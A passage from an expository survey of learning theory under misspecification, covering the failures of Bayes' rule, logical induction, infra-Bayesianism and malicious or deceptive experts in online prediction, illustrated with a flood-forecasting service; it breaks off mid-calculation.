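Now suppose that a coin is fair, but the learner has only two hypotheses, one that puts the probability of heads at 40 per cent and one that puts it at 60 per cent. Both start with half the weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by about 0.405 with equal probability on every flip.

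After 10,000 flips, the log-odds are typically about 40 from zero, or odds of more than 10^17 to 1. The chance that neither hypothesis has reached 99 per cent is about 9 per cent. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on one hypothesis, even though both are equally wrong. The favoured hypothesis will keep changing, because the log-odds follow a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. But a change may take a long time. In half of all runs of 10,000 flips, the two hypotheses never have equal posterior probability during the last 5,000.

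Regret stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, throughout. The regret bound compares the learner only with its own two hypotheses, and both do badly. A forecaster who said 50 per cent every time would lose about 190 nats less than the learner over the 10,000 flips. The learner's first forecast was also 50 per cent, the average of its two hypotheses, so it would have done better if it had never updated.

Something similar happens with real data. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes a paradox in reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. When several candidate trees are almost equally right or wrong, a Bayesian analysis of a very large data set can assign more and more probability to an incorrect tree. New priors on branch lengths improved the results.

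### What else can fail

The coin example shows both the oscillation and the poor calibration that Demski and Garrabrant warn of. For thousands of flips, the learner assigns heads a probability of 60 per cent, but heads comes up half the time.

They also list three kinds of failure that accurate forecasts can hide:

- **Averages.** The estimate of a mean can be arbitrarily bad. The average yearly damage from floods, for instance, may depend mostly on a disaster so rare that a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it and lose almost no weight.
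- **Hidden quantities.** A hypothesis may forecast the river well from a wrong estimate of how much water is in the soil. Bayes' rule compares only the forecasts, so this estimate goes uncorrected. It could then mislead a farmer who uses it to decide when to plant.
- **Causes.** A hypothesis may treat the opening of a dam's gates as the cause of high water when the operator opens them in response to it. Its forecasts may be good until someone tries to prevent a flood by keeping the gates shut.

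Demski and Garrabrant also argue that realizability is hard to achieve for any learner that is part of the world it models. A complete model of that world would have to include the learner, so it could not fit inside the learner. Forecasts can also change what they describe. In one of their examples, builders read a map of an unfinished road and then build the road differently, so no map can be right. The problem also appears in mathematics, where no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A learner that starts from a computable distribution and updates on each newly proved theorem has no correct hypothesis to settle on, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

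### A good hypothesis that Bayes' rule overlooks

The two hypotheses about the coin were equally bad, so perhaps no method could have chosen well between them. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a case where one hypothesis is clearly the best, yet Bayes' rule still puts more weight on worse ones, however much data there is.

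Their hypotheses are classifiers, rules that label each example 0 or 1. Their construction allows a range of error rates, including these:

- One good classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples, at random.
- An endless list of bad classifiers each err on 35 per cent.
- On the easy examples, which are 30 per cent of the total, every bad classifier is right.
- On the other 70 per cent, each bad classifier is right or wrong as if by the toss of its own coin.

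To use Bayes' rule, the learner must first turn each classifier into a probability forecast. The standard method assumes that a classifier's error rate is the same on every example. This assumption is false here, so the resulting model is misspecified.

After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, any given bad classifier has a chance of roughly 1 in 2^7,000 of a perfect record. Since the list is endless, some bad classifier on it will have a perfect record, probably among the first 2^7,000 or so. Grünwald and Langford use priors that fall off slowly along the list, so this lucky classifier's prior weight is not much below 2^−7,000. The good classifier has a far higher prior weight, but it has made about 2,000 mistakes, and the probability it gives to the data is only about 2^−7,219. Ignoring smaller terms, the lucky classifier ends up with 2^219 times the weight of the good one, even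 though it will err on 35 per cent of new examples. More data will reveal its errors, but by then another bad classifier further down the list will have a perfect record.

Grünwald and Langford proved that MAP prediction ends up with the error rate of the bad classifiers, with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The full mixture does better by at most an arbitrarily small margin. In their construction, the learner's error rate can exceed the best classifier's by at most 16 percentage points, when the rates are 36 and 20 per cent.

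They also proved that, in the long run, the mixture's share of mistakes cannot exceed the entropy of the best classifier's error rate, measured in bits. This limit is weak, since an error rate of 20 per cent allows the mixture to be wrong 72 per cent of the time. It fits with the log-loss bound, because the mixture loses at least one bit on each mistake and the best classifier loses 0.72 bits per example on average. The mixture can therefore have low regret in log loss and still make far more mistakes than the best classifier.

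Grünwald and Langford show that a different algorithm can solve the problem. It chooses the classifier with the best value of a formula called the Occam's Razor bound, and they prove that its error rate approaches the best available for every prior that gives all classifiers some weight. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls the models in the original construction quite artificial, and adds that with finitely many models, the method eventually selects the best one. Before then, it may choose arbitrarily bad ones, even when the data set is fairly large.

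### Lower learning rates as a repair

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen found the same kind of failure in ordinary regression, that is, fitting a curve to points. They generated each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to pure noise around zero. On tails, they placed the point at exactly (0, 0).

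In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the learner averaged over polynomials of up to degree 50, given 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0). The best curve is a flat line at zero, and the prior gave the flat-line model substantial weight, but standard Bayes fitted a curve with large wiggles and predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the flat line and ought to make the problem easier, but they have no noise, and the models are misspecified because they assume equally large noise everywhere. In the main experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data grew. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the misspecification, standard Bayes did very well. They have simulations but no proof, and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

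Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to a difference between a mixture and the models in it. Each model assumes the same noise level everywhere, but a mixture's predictive distribution can be narrow where the models' curves agree and wide where they don't. The mixture can therefore achieve a much lower log loss than the model that is best on average, although never lower than the model that is best in hindsight. As a result, log loss can favor a mixture of bad curves, which has a higher squared error. They consider standard Bayes fine for a user who cares only about log loss.

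Their fix is to lower the learning rate η, which is 1 in Bayes' rule. This gives a tempered posterior, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gives the data, raised to the power η. At η = 0 the weights would never change. Their SafeBayes algorithm sets η from the data. Its basic form tries several rates and measures how well a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the tempered posterior, would have predicted each next point. This test penalizes a posterior that relies on the errors of many bad curves cancelling out. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes selected a rate of about 0.4, and its predictions were very good. Across the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right. Choosing η by Bayes' rule itself did not work, because the resulting rate was too high.

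A lower rate also has drawbacks. At η = 0.4, the ceiling on log-loss regret for a forecaster with a prior weight of 1/1,000 rises from 6.9 nats to 17.3. When a liar assigns 10 per cent probability to the actual outcome and an honest forecaster assigns 90, the liar's relative weight falls by a factor of 2.4 instead of 9. Tempering at that rate doesn't help much with the fair coin either, since after 10,000 flips the odds would still typically be about ten million to one. Keeping them below three to one would take a rate of about 0.024, close to Hedge's rate for two forecasters over 10,000 rounds.

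### Hypotheses that arrive late

If no hypothesis is right, a natural response is to add new ones. This approach is called open-minded Bayesianism, and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed several formal versions of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that, once the true hypothesis has been proposed, all these versions converge if only finitely many more hypotheses are added. If new hypotheses keep being added forever, any of the versions can fail to converge.

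In the simplest version, the learner can give a new hypothesis any posterior weight. Suppose the true chance of a 1 is 90 per cent and the learner already has this hypothesis. If new hypotheses that predict a 0 with certainty keep arriving, and the learner gives each one 15 per cent of the weight, its forecast for a 0 is at least 15 per cent each time and never settles at the correct 10 per cent.

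A stricter version sets aside a fixed reserve of prior weight and gives each new hypothesis a share of what remains. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this also fails, because a new hypothesis can be written to fit past data perfectly. In their example, the data are flips of a fair coin, and each new hypothesis gives probability 1 to all the flips so far, then makes a biased forecast for the next one. The first new hypothesis receives half the reserve, the second a quarter, and so on. Each flip since the previous addition doubles the latest hypothesis's advantage over a forecast of 50 per cent. If the reserve was half the total prior, the tenth new hypothesis needs only 13 flips since the ninth to take more than half the posterior, even though its prior weight is below a thousandth. It can then distort the next forecast, and this can happen again without end. In the flood service, a saboteur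 could do this by joining late with a model that "predicts" every past flood.

The remedy, which comes from online learning, is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had made the same forecasts as the learner up to the time it arrived. Its fit to old data then has no effect, and its posterior weight on arrival equals its prior weight. Using this method and the fixed reserve, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the true hypothesis has joined, the learner's forecasts for the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They conjecture, but have not proved, that forecasts about the more distant future converge too. Their theorem also does not specify when the learner should look for new hypotheses.

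## Theorems for learners whose hypotheses are all incomplete

Open-minded Bayesianism converges only after someone proposes the true hypothesis. That may never happen, because a complete description of a river is too large for any learner to hold, and a town that reacts to its own flood forecasts is even harder to describe. Three theories offer guarantees that don't require the true hypothesis. In all three, a hypothesis can correctly describe one pattern and leave the rest of the world unspecified.

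### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A Bayesian has no true hypothesis to settle on in mathematics, so this learner runs a market. Its probability for a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process, such as a community that publishes checked proofs, slowly reveals which statements are theorems.

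The hypotheses are traders, programs that read the prices each day and place orders. A trader can be useful without predicting whether any particular statement is true. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10, since each share of a true statement is worth $1.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. "Possible" here means in any world consistent with the proofs published so far. The logical induction criterion is that no trader running in polynomial time exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable learner can meet this criterion for any such process of proof. Their construction works as follows:

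1. List all the efficient traders, and let trader k start on day k. Make one copy of it for each whole-dollar budget b, and scale down any order that could push the copy's losses past its budget.
2. Add up the orders of all the copies, giving each copy a weight of 2^−(k+b).
3. On day n, set prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, the combined gain is then less than $1.

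Suitable prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The same rule lets the market price statements about itself. For a series of statements of the form "this statement's price today is below 80 cents", the price converges to 80 cents.

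### Why a budget resembles a prior weight

The weights limit how much any one trader can earn. The other copies together can lose at most $2, and the combined gain is below $1, so a copy's weighted profit is below $3. Its unweighted profit is therefore below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144.

Bayes' rule can be described in similar terms, with prior weight as starting capital that moves each round from poor forecasters to good ones. A hypothesis that starts with a share w of the capital can multiply it by at most 1/w, because its share can't exceed 1. The logarithm of 1/w is the regret bound from the earlier sections.

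The profit limit forces the market to learn patterns. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, the statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is a theorem, but its proof may require running the program for years. A trader can buy one share whenever the day's statement costs less than 90 cents, wait for the proof, and then buy again. It never risks more than $1 and gains at least 10 cents each time. If it is the tenth trader, the profit limit lets it do this at most 61,440 times. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take.

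This gives no useful bound on speed, because the limit is on purchases, not days. The trader has to wait for each proof before it can safely buy again, and the market may misprice many other statements in the meantime. Most traders also have tiny weights. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 20-bit program may be about the millionth trader, with a weight of around 2^−1,000,000.

A better design could improve these numbers, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no logical inductor can have a computable deadline for learning. If a formula gave, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1, a computer could use it to decide which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

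An adversarial trader can distort a price only by trading at a bad price, and it loses money when the proof arrives. In the construction above, the copies of the tenth trader can together lose at most a fifth of a cent, after weighting, beyond what they have earned. A trader can also lose its earnings, so an adversarial one could profit from honest trades for years, then spend the money on distorting one important price. The criterion permits this because it rules out only unlimited profit.

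### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend a related idea from beliefs to decisions. Each day, an agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it, and the agent announces an estimate of its own reward. The theory has two requirements:

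- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

An auction can meet both requirements. Each hypothesis has an account, receives a small daily allowance, and bids for the right to make the day's decision. It bids the reward it promises or its whole account, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid and collects the actual reward, and the agent uses the bid as its estimate of that reward.

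Suppose a town has an old pump that always gives a reward of 0.6 and a new one that always gives 0.2. Hypothesis 1 recommends the old pump and promises 0.6. Hypothesis 2 recommends the new pump and promises 1. On the morning of day n, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²), which Oesterheld and colleagues give as an example.

On day 1, hypothesis 1 has 1 in its account and bids 0.6, while hypothesis 2 can bid only 0.25. Hypothesis 1 wins, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. By day 6, hypothesis 2 has saved 0.6125 and outbids hypothesis 1. The town tries the new pump and earns 0.2, which leaves 0.2 in hypothesis 2's account. Hypothesis 2 must now save again from a shrinking allowance, so its next wins come on days 32, 161, 800 and 3,965. Over 10,000 days, its false promise leads to five bad days, and the town loses a total reward of 2.

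The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the average loss from them goes to zero. No account can go negative, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance. With this formula, that limit is about 16 over 10,000 days, even for an infinite list of hypotheses.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can identify, for each decision, an option and a minimum reward that the option guarantees, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. A separate theorem covers rewards that are unpredictable only in practice. For instance, an agent might choose each day between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the agent learns to choose the digit whenever the fixed payment is below one half.

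These guarantees can also take a very long time to matter. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 10^26 days to save more than 0.6, even if its advice were excellent. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but permit more overestimation.

A patient saboteur can build up an account too. Suppose its advice earns 0.7 a day, but it promises only 0.61, just enough to outbid hypothesis 1. It saves 0.09 a day, so after 1,000 days it has 90, not counting its allowance. It can then win the auction for 147 more days while earning the town nothing. The theorem still holds, because the town's average over the whole period is 0.61, but 147 days are more than enough for an adversary that needs only one bad day.

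### When regret is the wrong target

The theory does not judge agents by regret, because the reward of a rejected option may depend on the agent's choice. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a safe option pays 0.5, and the other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the safe option would therefore get 0, not 1, by switching. No deterministic agent can have low regret in this example, but an agent that meets their two requirements learns to take the 0.5.

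An agent can achieve low regret by randomizing if the environment cannot predict the random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues object to making low regret a requirement of rationality, since minimizing regret can mean minimizing the rewards the agent actually receives.

### Hypotheses that allow a range

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, still judges learners by regret but changes what counts as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of probability distributions, and the environment may choose any distribution in the set. In the earlier example of a fair coin, a Bayesian whose hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40 and 60 per cent had no true hypothesis. The hypothesis that the chance lies between 40 and 60 per cent would be true, and would remain so even if the coin's bias changed from toss to toss within that range.

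The learner judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose keeping the sirens silent gives a reward of 1 on a dry day and 0 on a flood day, while sounding them always gives 0.7. If the chance of a flood lies between 20 and 40 per cent, silence has a worst-case expected reward of 0.6, so the learner sounds the sirens. The maximin reward, which is the highest worst-case expected reward available, is 0.7.

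Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret against this value:

regret = T × maximin reward − expected total reward

They take the largest value of this difference over all environments that the hypothesis allows. These environments can react to everything the learner has done so far.

Their algorithm estimates what each action will lead to by running a prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits when the market's forecasts fall outside the set that the hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which means that no bettor can profit for long. With N hypotheses, the total squared Hellinger error relative to any true hypothesis is therefore at most

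β = ln(2N/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is close to the corresponding Bayesian bound.

Accuracy in this sense does not prevent wishful thinking. If a true hypothesis says only that an action earns at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it, even if the action always earns 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate, with the same probability, to

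α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

The regret theorem combines these two limits with a measure of how hard the decision problem is:

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

D(ε), the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the learner may have to give up when its actions reveal too little to separate the hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001, β is 16.8, α is 596 and ε is 0.041. If D(ε) equaled ε, the regret bound would be about 1,418, or 0.14 per round. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, that if D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a power of T with an exponent smaller than 1.

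False hypotheses raise β only logarithmically, so adding 999,000 of them to the original 1,000 raises it from 16.8 to 23.7. They can also raise D(ε), which depends on the whole list of hypotheses, if the learner's actions reveal too little to rule them out. A hypothesis could avoid refutation by allowing every distribution, but its maximin reward would then be so low that any action would match it. As with the other theories, one disastrous round adds at most 1 to the regret, which is well within the bound.

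### Learners that face each other

When two Bayesian learners play a repeated game, each needs to put some prior weight on the other's actual strategy. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. The condition is hard to satisfy because a learner that considers every strategy of a certain complexity is often more complex than all of them. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit. Two such agents with the same limit are therefore outside each other's hypotheses.

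Infra-Bayesianism avoids the problem with a hypothesis that describes the rules of the game and lets the opponent do anything. This hypothesis is true whatever the opponent's strategy, and the regret bound promises nearly the maximin reward. Appel and Kosoy apply this to games with several steps. For T games of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret bound grows roughly as

H × √(S³AT)

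With ten steps, five states and two actions, this falls below one unit of reward per game only after 25,000 games, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one can achieve √T. If the learner were instead compared with the best fixed plan in hindsight, its regret in some of these games would have to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

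The maximin reward can be a poor target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting, it is only the reward for mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in this game. But their theorem allows almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone, so it does not predict cooperation.

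### What low regret still permits

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". In one example, an agent takes a clearly worse action as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the agent makes only two mistakes on average. Its regret is also low under every other hypothesis that treats the rounds as independent. But if the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever.

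Sets of distributions do not remove this flaw. If the worst-case environment has enough control to produce a perfectly alternating pattern, it can usually do more harm by producing bad observations every time. A learner can therefore have low regret without any defence against the alternating pattern.

Partial hypotheses do help in another of Matolcsi's examples. The bad observation appears on every day whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square greater than 1). No finite-state model describes this sequence, but a simple partial hypothesis specifies that every fourth and every ninth day is good and leaves the other days open. This hypothesis allows the environment to make up to two-thirds of days bad. The square-free pattern makes about 61 per cent bad, which is close to that worst case. If the pattern also triggered a serious mistake, the learner's regret under this hypothesis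 would be high. A low-regret learner that includes this hypothesis must therefore avoid the mistake.

Matolcsi's main objection is that unexpected good luck weakens the theory's guarantees. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and it expects the worst from everything it cannot model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, which is better luck than its hypotheses allowed for, so the theory no longer rules out touching the stove. Regret is measured against the maximin reward, so if that is 0.6 and luck raises the available reward to 0.9, the agent can waste 0.3 a day and still have no regret.

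Matolcsi doubts that we can solve this problem by adding hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything except the stove. If the average covers a fixed number of days, longer and longer runs of bad days will eventually refute every such hypothesis. If it covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis must refer to the length of that life, and the agent could need half its life to test it, so the definition of learning fails.

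In another example, the prior includes a family of hypotheses predicting that coded messages will ask the agent to take a worse action until some future day, after which it will be rewarded. If no other likely hypothesis predicts such messages, their appearance gives this family most of the weight. An environment outside the agent's hypotheses can then send one false promise of reward after another, and the agent may obey for much of its life. Infra-Bayesian agents can fail in the same way. The prior has to be contrived, and Matolcsi thinks one favouring simple hypotheses might avoid the problem. In a related case without actions, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor learns that every even-numbered bit is 1, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. Matolcsi lists the problem as unsolved when the even-numbered bits are 1 only with some fixed probability.

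The charge of pessimism can be partly answered, because an infra-Bayesian learner assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it has many hypotheses. If one of them correctly assigns a very low probability to a stroke in the next minute, the learner can discover this and plan accordingly. Appel and Kosoy add that a learner with low regret against every true hypothesis does at least about as well as the most optimistic of them guarantees. The agent with the stove is therefore protected if one of its true hypotheses accounts for most of its good luck. Matolcsi accepts this, but sees no clear way to tell how detailed the hypotheses would have to be.

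## Constructed adversaries: lying, deceptive and overconfident experts

A regret bound applies even to malicious hypotheses, but it doesn't describe how they would behave. Several researchers have therefore deliberately added a bad expert to the prediction game and worked out how much harm it can do.

### One honest expert and one liar

*Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a game with two experts who answer yes or no each round. The honest expert is right with probability μ, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious expert knows the outcome in advance, sees the whole history, and decides each round whether to lie. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and its loss is the distance between that average and the outcome. The learner then multiplies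 the weight of each expert who was wrong by a fixed number ε. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, also known as exponential weights, with a learning rate of ln(1/ε).

Suppose the honest forecaster is right on 90 per cent of days, and the flood service halves a forecaster's weight after each mistake. Following the honest forecaster alone would give an average loss of 0.1 a day. If the other forecaster lies every day, it soon has almost no weight, and its lies add about 1.3 to the service's total loss, however long the service runs.

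That figure follows from a formula that Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) give in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*. They prove that if the malicious expert must fix its whole plan in advance, no plan does much better in the long run than lying every time. They conclude that multiplicative weights is not robust, because always lying does almost as much damage as the best plan. But in this setting even the best plan adds almost nothing to the average loss over a long period.

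A malicious expert that can react to its own weight does more harm. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang give a simple strategy for it, which in the flood example works as follows:

1. At a weight of one half, it lies. If the honest forecaster is right, the liar's weight falls to one third. If the honest forecaster is also wrong, the weights stay the same and the service suffers the maximum loss of 1.
2. At a weight of one third, it tells the truth. Its weight stays there until the honest forecaster makes a mistake, and then returns to one half.

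The service's average loss is then

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(½ − ⅓) = 0.115

The malicious forecaster therefore adds 150 to the total loss over 10,000 days. The last bracket is the difference between the forecaster's two weights, so a harsher penalty for a mistake increases the damage.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang also proved that no strategy by the malicious expert can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here. A learner that follows only the expert who is ahead has this average loss if the malicious expert tells the truth while behind and lies while ahead. The malicious expert then catches up only when the honest expert errs, and falls back only when the honest expert is right, so it spends a share μ of the time behind and 1 − μ ahead. The learner's average loss is 1 − μ in rounds when the malicious expert is behind and 1 when it is ahead, which averages to 1 − μ² overall.

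The liar's best strategy falls somewhere between these two results. Etesami and colleagues showed how to compute it by working backwards from the last round, in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of rounds. They also cite an earlier result that, under log loss, lying every time is best even for an expert that can react, because the immediate damage outweighs the lost credibility.

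### Why this does not contradict the regret bound

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". This applies when ε is fixed. Hedge's bound for a fixed learning rate η contains the term ηT/8, which grows in proportion to time. Halving a weight corresponds to η = 0.693, so the bound allows an extra loss of 867 over 10,000 days. The strategy above causes an extra loss of 150.

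The remedy in the same paper is to lower the learning rate over time, to √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. The ordinary regret bound then limits the extra loss to about 118 over 10,000 days, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ. By day 10,000, the rate is about 0.024 and one lie moves the liar's weight only from 50 to 49.4 per cent, so the liar can no longer gain by building up trust and then lying.

| Service's rule | Malicious forecaster's strategy | Extra loss over 10,000 days |
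|---|---|---|
| Halve weights after mistakes | Lie every day | About 1.3 |
| Halve weights after mistakes | Lie at weight ½, tell the truth at ⅓ | 150 |
| Halve weights after mistakes | Any | At most 867 |
| Lower the learning rate over time | Any | At most 118 |

Bayraktar and colleagues call the falling rate asymptotically optimal, because a liar that never stops lying can always keep the average loss at 1 − μ or more. This is true for a learner that only averages the two experts. A forecaster that lies every day reveals the outcome, so the service could add a third hypothesis that always predicts the opposite of the liar's forecast.

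### Deceivers

The philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz also described experts that are accurate until the learner favours them and wrong afterwards, calling them deceivers in *The Meta-Inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008). He was working on Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. His answer relies on meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods by favouring those with the best records.

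The simplest version is to imitate the best method so far, but deceivers can defeat it. Suppose the flood service follows whichever of three forecasters has the best record. One is honest and is right on 60 per cent of days. The other two know the outcomes, and each is wrong on the days when the service follows it and right on all other days. Whenever a deceiver takes the lead, it errs until another forecaster overtakes it. In the long run, all three are right about 60 per cent of the time, and the service follows each deceiver on about 40 per cent of days and the honest forecaster on about 20 per cent. The service is therefore wrong on about 88 per cent of days, although each forecaster is wrong on only about 40 per cent.

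Weighted averaging prevents this because it shifts weight between forecasters gradually. A deceiver that holds 51 per cent of the weight when it errs causes a loss of 0.51 instead of 1, and its weight then falls. Hedge's bound holds for any forecasts, including ones that depend on the learner's current weights. With three forecasters and 10,000 days, it limits the regret to 74, so the service's total loss is at most about 4,074, compared with about 8,800 for imitating the best. Schurz also used weights proportional to each method's lead over the learner, with zero weight for methods that are behind. The regret bound for these weights is √(NT), or 173 in this example.

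If the service must answer yes or no, it can follow a randomly chosen forecaster, as Hedge does, but the deceivers must not be able to foresee the choice, or the chosen forecaster could be wrong every time. Schurz instead proposed a team of meta-inductivists who divide their yes and no answers in proportion to the weights. The bound then applies to the team's average success, but not to each member's.

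Philosophers have questioned how much of Hume's problem this solves. Eckhart Arnold replied in 2010 that the result fails when there are infinitely many competing methods. Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2020 that Schurz's argument comes remarkably close to its aim, with two qualifications. It needs the premise that scientific prediction has so far been much more successful than its rivals, and it justifies only staying with science for now. He added that the argument needs a guarantee that holds for a growing pool of methods.

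David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems raise a further difficulty. Every prediction method, including meta-induction, is wrong half the time on average if all possible yes/no sequences are weighted equally. This is consistent with the regret bound, because in almost all sequences the outcomes look like coin tosses and no method in a small pool does much better than chance.

### When the record is false

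So far, the service has always learned whether the river flooded. In another group of studies, the adversary tampers with the experts' results.

In *Prediction against a limited adversary*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) let the adversary alter one expert's result per round. The adversary must choose the expert, and whether to make that expert right or wrong, without seeing the outcome or the learner's choice. Each unaltered expert is right with a fixed probability that both the adversary and the learner know. Altered results count as real in scoring both the learner and the experts the learner is compared with.

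The adversary's main tactic is to make all the experts equally good on average. If one forecaster is right on 75 per cent of days and another on 25 per cent, the adversary can bring both to 50 per cent by making the better one wrong on a third of days and the worse one right on another third. The learner then has no reason to prefer either, but one will still come out ahead by luck. When the adversary can balance the experts this way, regret typically grows as the square root of the number of rounds, as it does against an adversary that controls every expert.

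Balancing is not always the adversary's best tactic. In one example from the paper, one expert is always wrong and two are always right. The only way to balance them is to make the bad one right every day, and then the learner never makes a mistake. The adversary does better by choosing one of the two good experts at random each day and making it wrong. After 10,000 days, whichever of the two was right more often is about 40 correct answers ahead of the learner.

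*Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees the experts' reported losses but is evaluated on the true ones. The adversary can falsify each expert's reported losses by a total of up to C, and at least one expert never makes a true mistake.

An adversary can force any learner to incur a loss of order C log K, where K is the number of experts. Suppose there are 1,024 forecasters and C is 20 days. The adversary divides time into ten periods of 20 days. In each period, a random half of the forecasters with clean records make a mistake every day, but the reports conceal this until the period ends. The learner can't tell the two halves apart, so it errs on about 100 of the 200 days. With accurate reports, it could have eliminated half of the candidates after one day.

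Exponential weights can match this limit, apart from a constant factor, if the learner knows C and sets its rate to 1/C. With a rate of 1, its loss can grow roughly as C². Sima and colleagues proved that when C is unknown, adjusting the rate as reports come in is not enough to match the limit, although a falling rate solved the problem of the reactive liar. For any power β between 1 and 1.5, and for every rule that sets the rate from past reports, the adversary can find a level of corruption at which the loss is at least of the order of C^β.

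The proof constructs an adversary that exploits the learner whether it reacts slowly or quickly to errors. At first, the reports show experts beginning to fail one after another. If the learner reacts slowly, it suffers many losses by following experts that have already failed. If it reacts quickly, large gaps open between the weights of certain experts. The adversary then makes the favoured experts err in turn and delays the reports of each run of errors until the run has ended, so the weights don't change during it.

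The solution is to restart. Since one expert is perfect, any loss reported for the best-looking expert means that some reports were falsified, and the learner uses this loss to estimate C. When the estimate turns out to be much too low, the learner raises it, lowers the learning rate and resets all weights to be equal, which removes the old gaps. The loss is then at most of the order of C log C log K. Sima and colleagues tested this on their own adversary, with between 16 and 4,096 experts over 20,000 rounds. The loss grew roughly as C to the power 1.03 with restarts and 1.44 with a common adaptive rate, so doubling C multiplied the loss by about 2.0 and 2.7 respectively.

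These results depend on the false reports. The ordinary regret bound still holds for a learner that sees its true losses, so a saboteur who can alter the flood records is more dangerous than one who can only make bad forecasts.

### Overconfident experts

Under log loss, a well-meaning expert can do great damage by being overconfident. In *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, Vovk (1999) considered how to combine experts known to be too categorical, as he says most human experts are. His remedy is to add an expert that always gives every outcome the same probability.

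For a yes/no outcome, suppose an expert with 99 per cent of the weight gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million. The uniform expert holds the other 1 per cent and says 50 per cent. The mixture's probability for the outcome is

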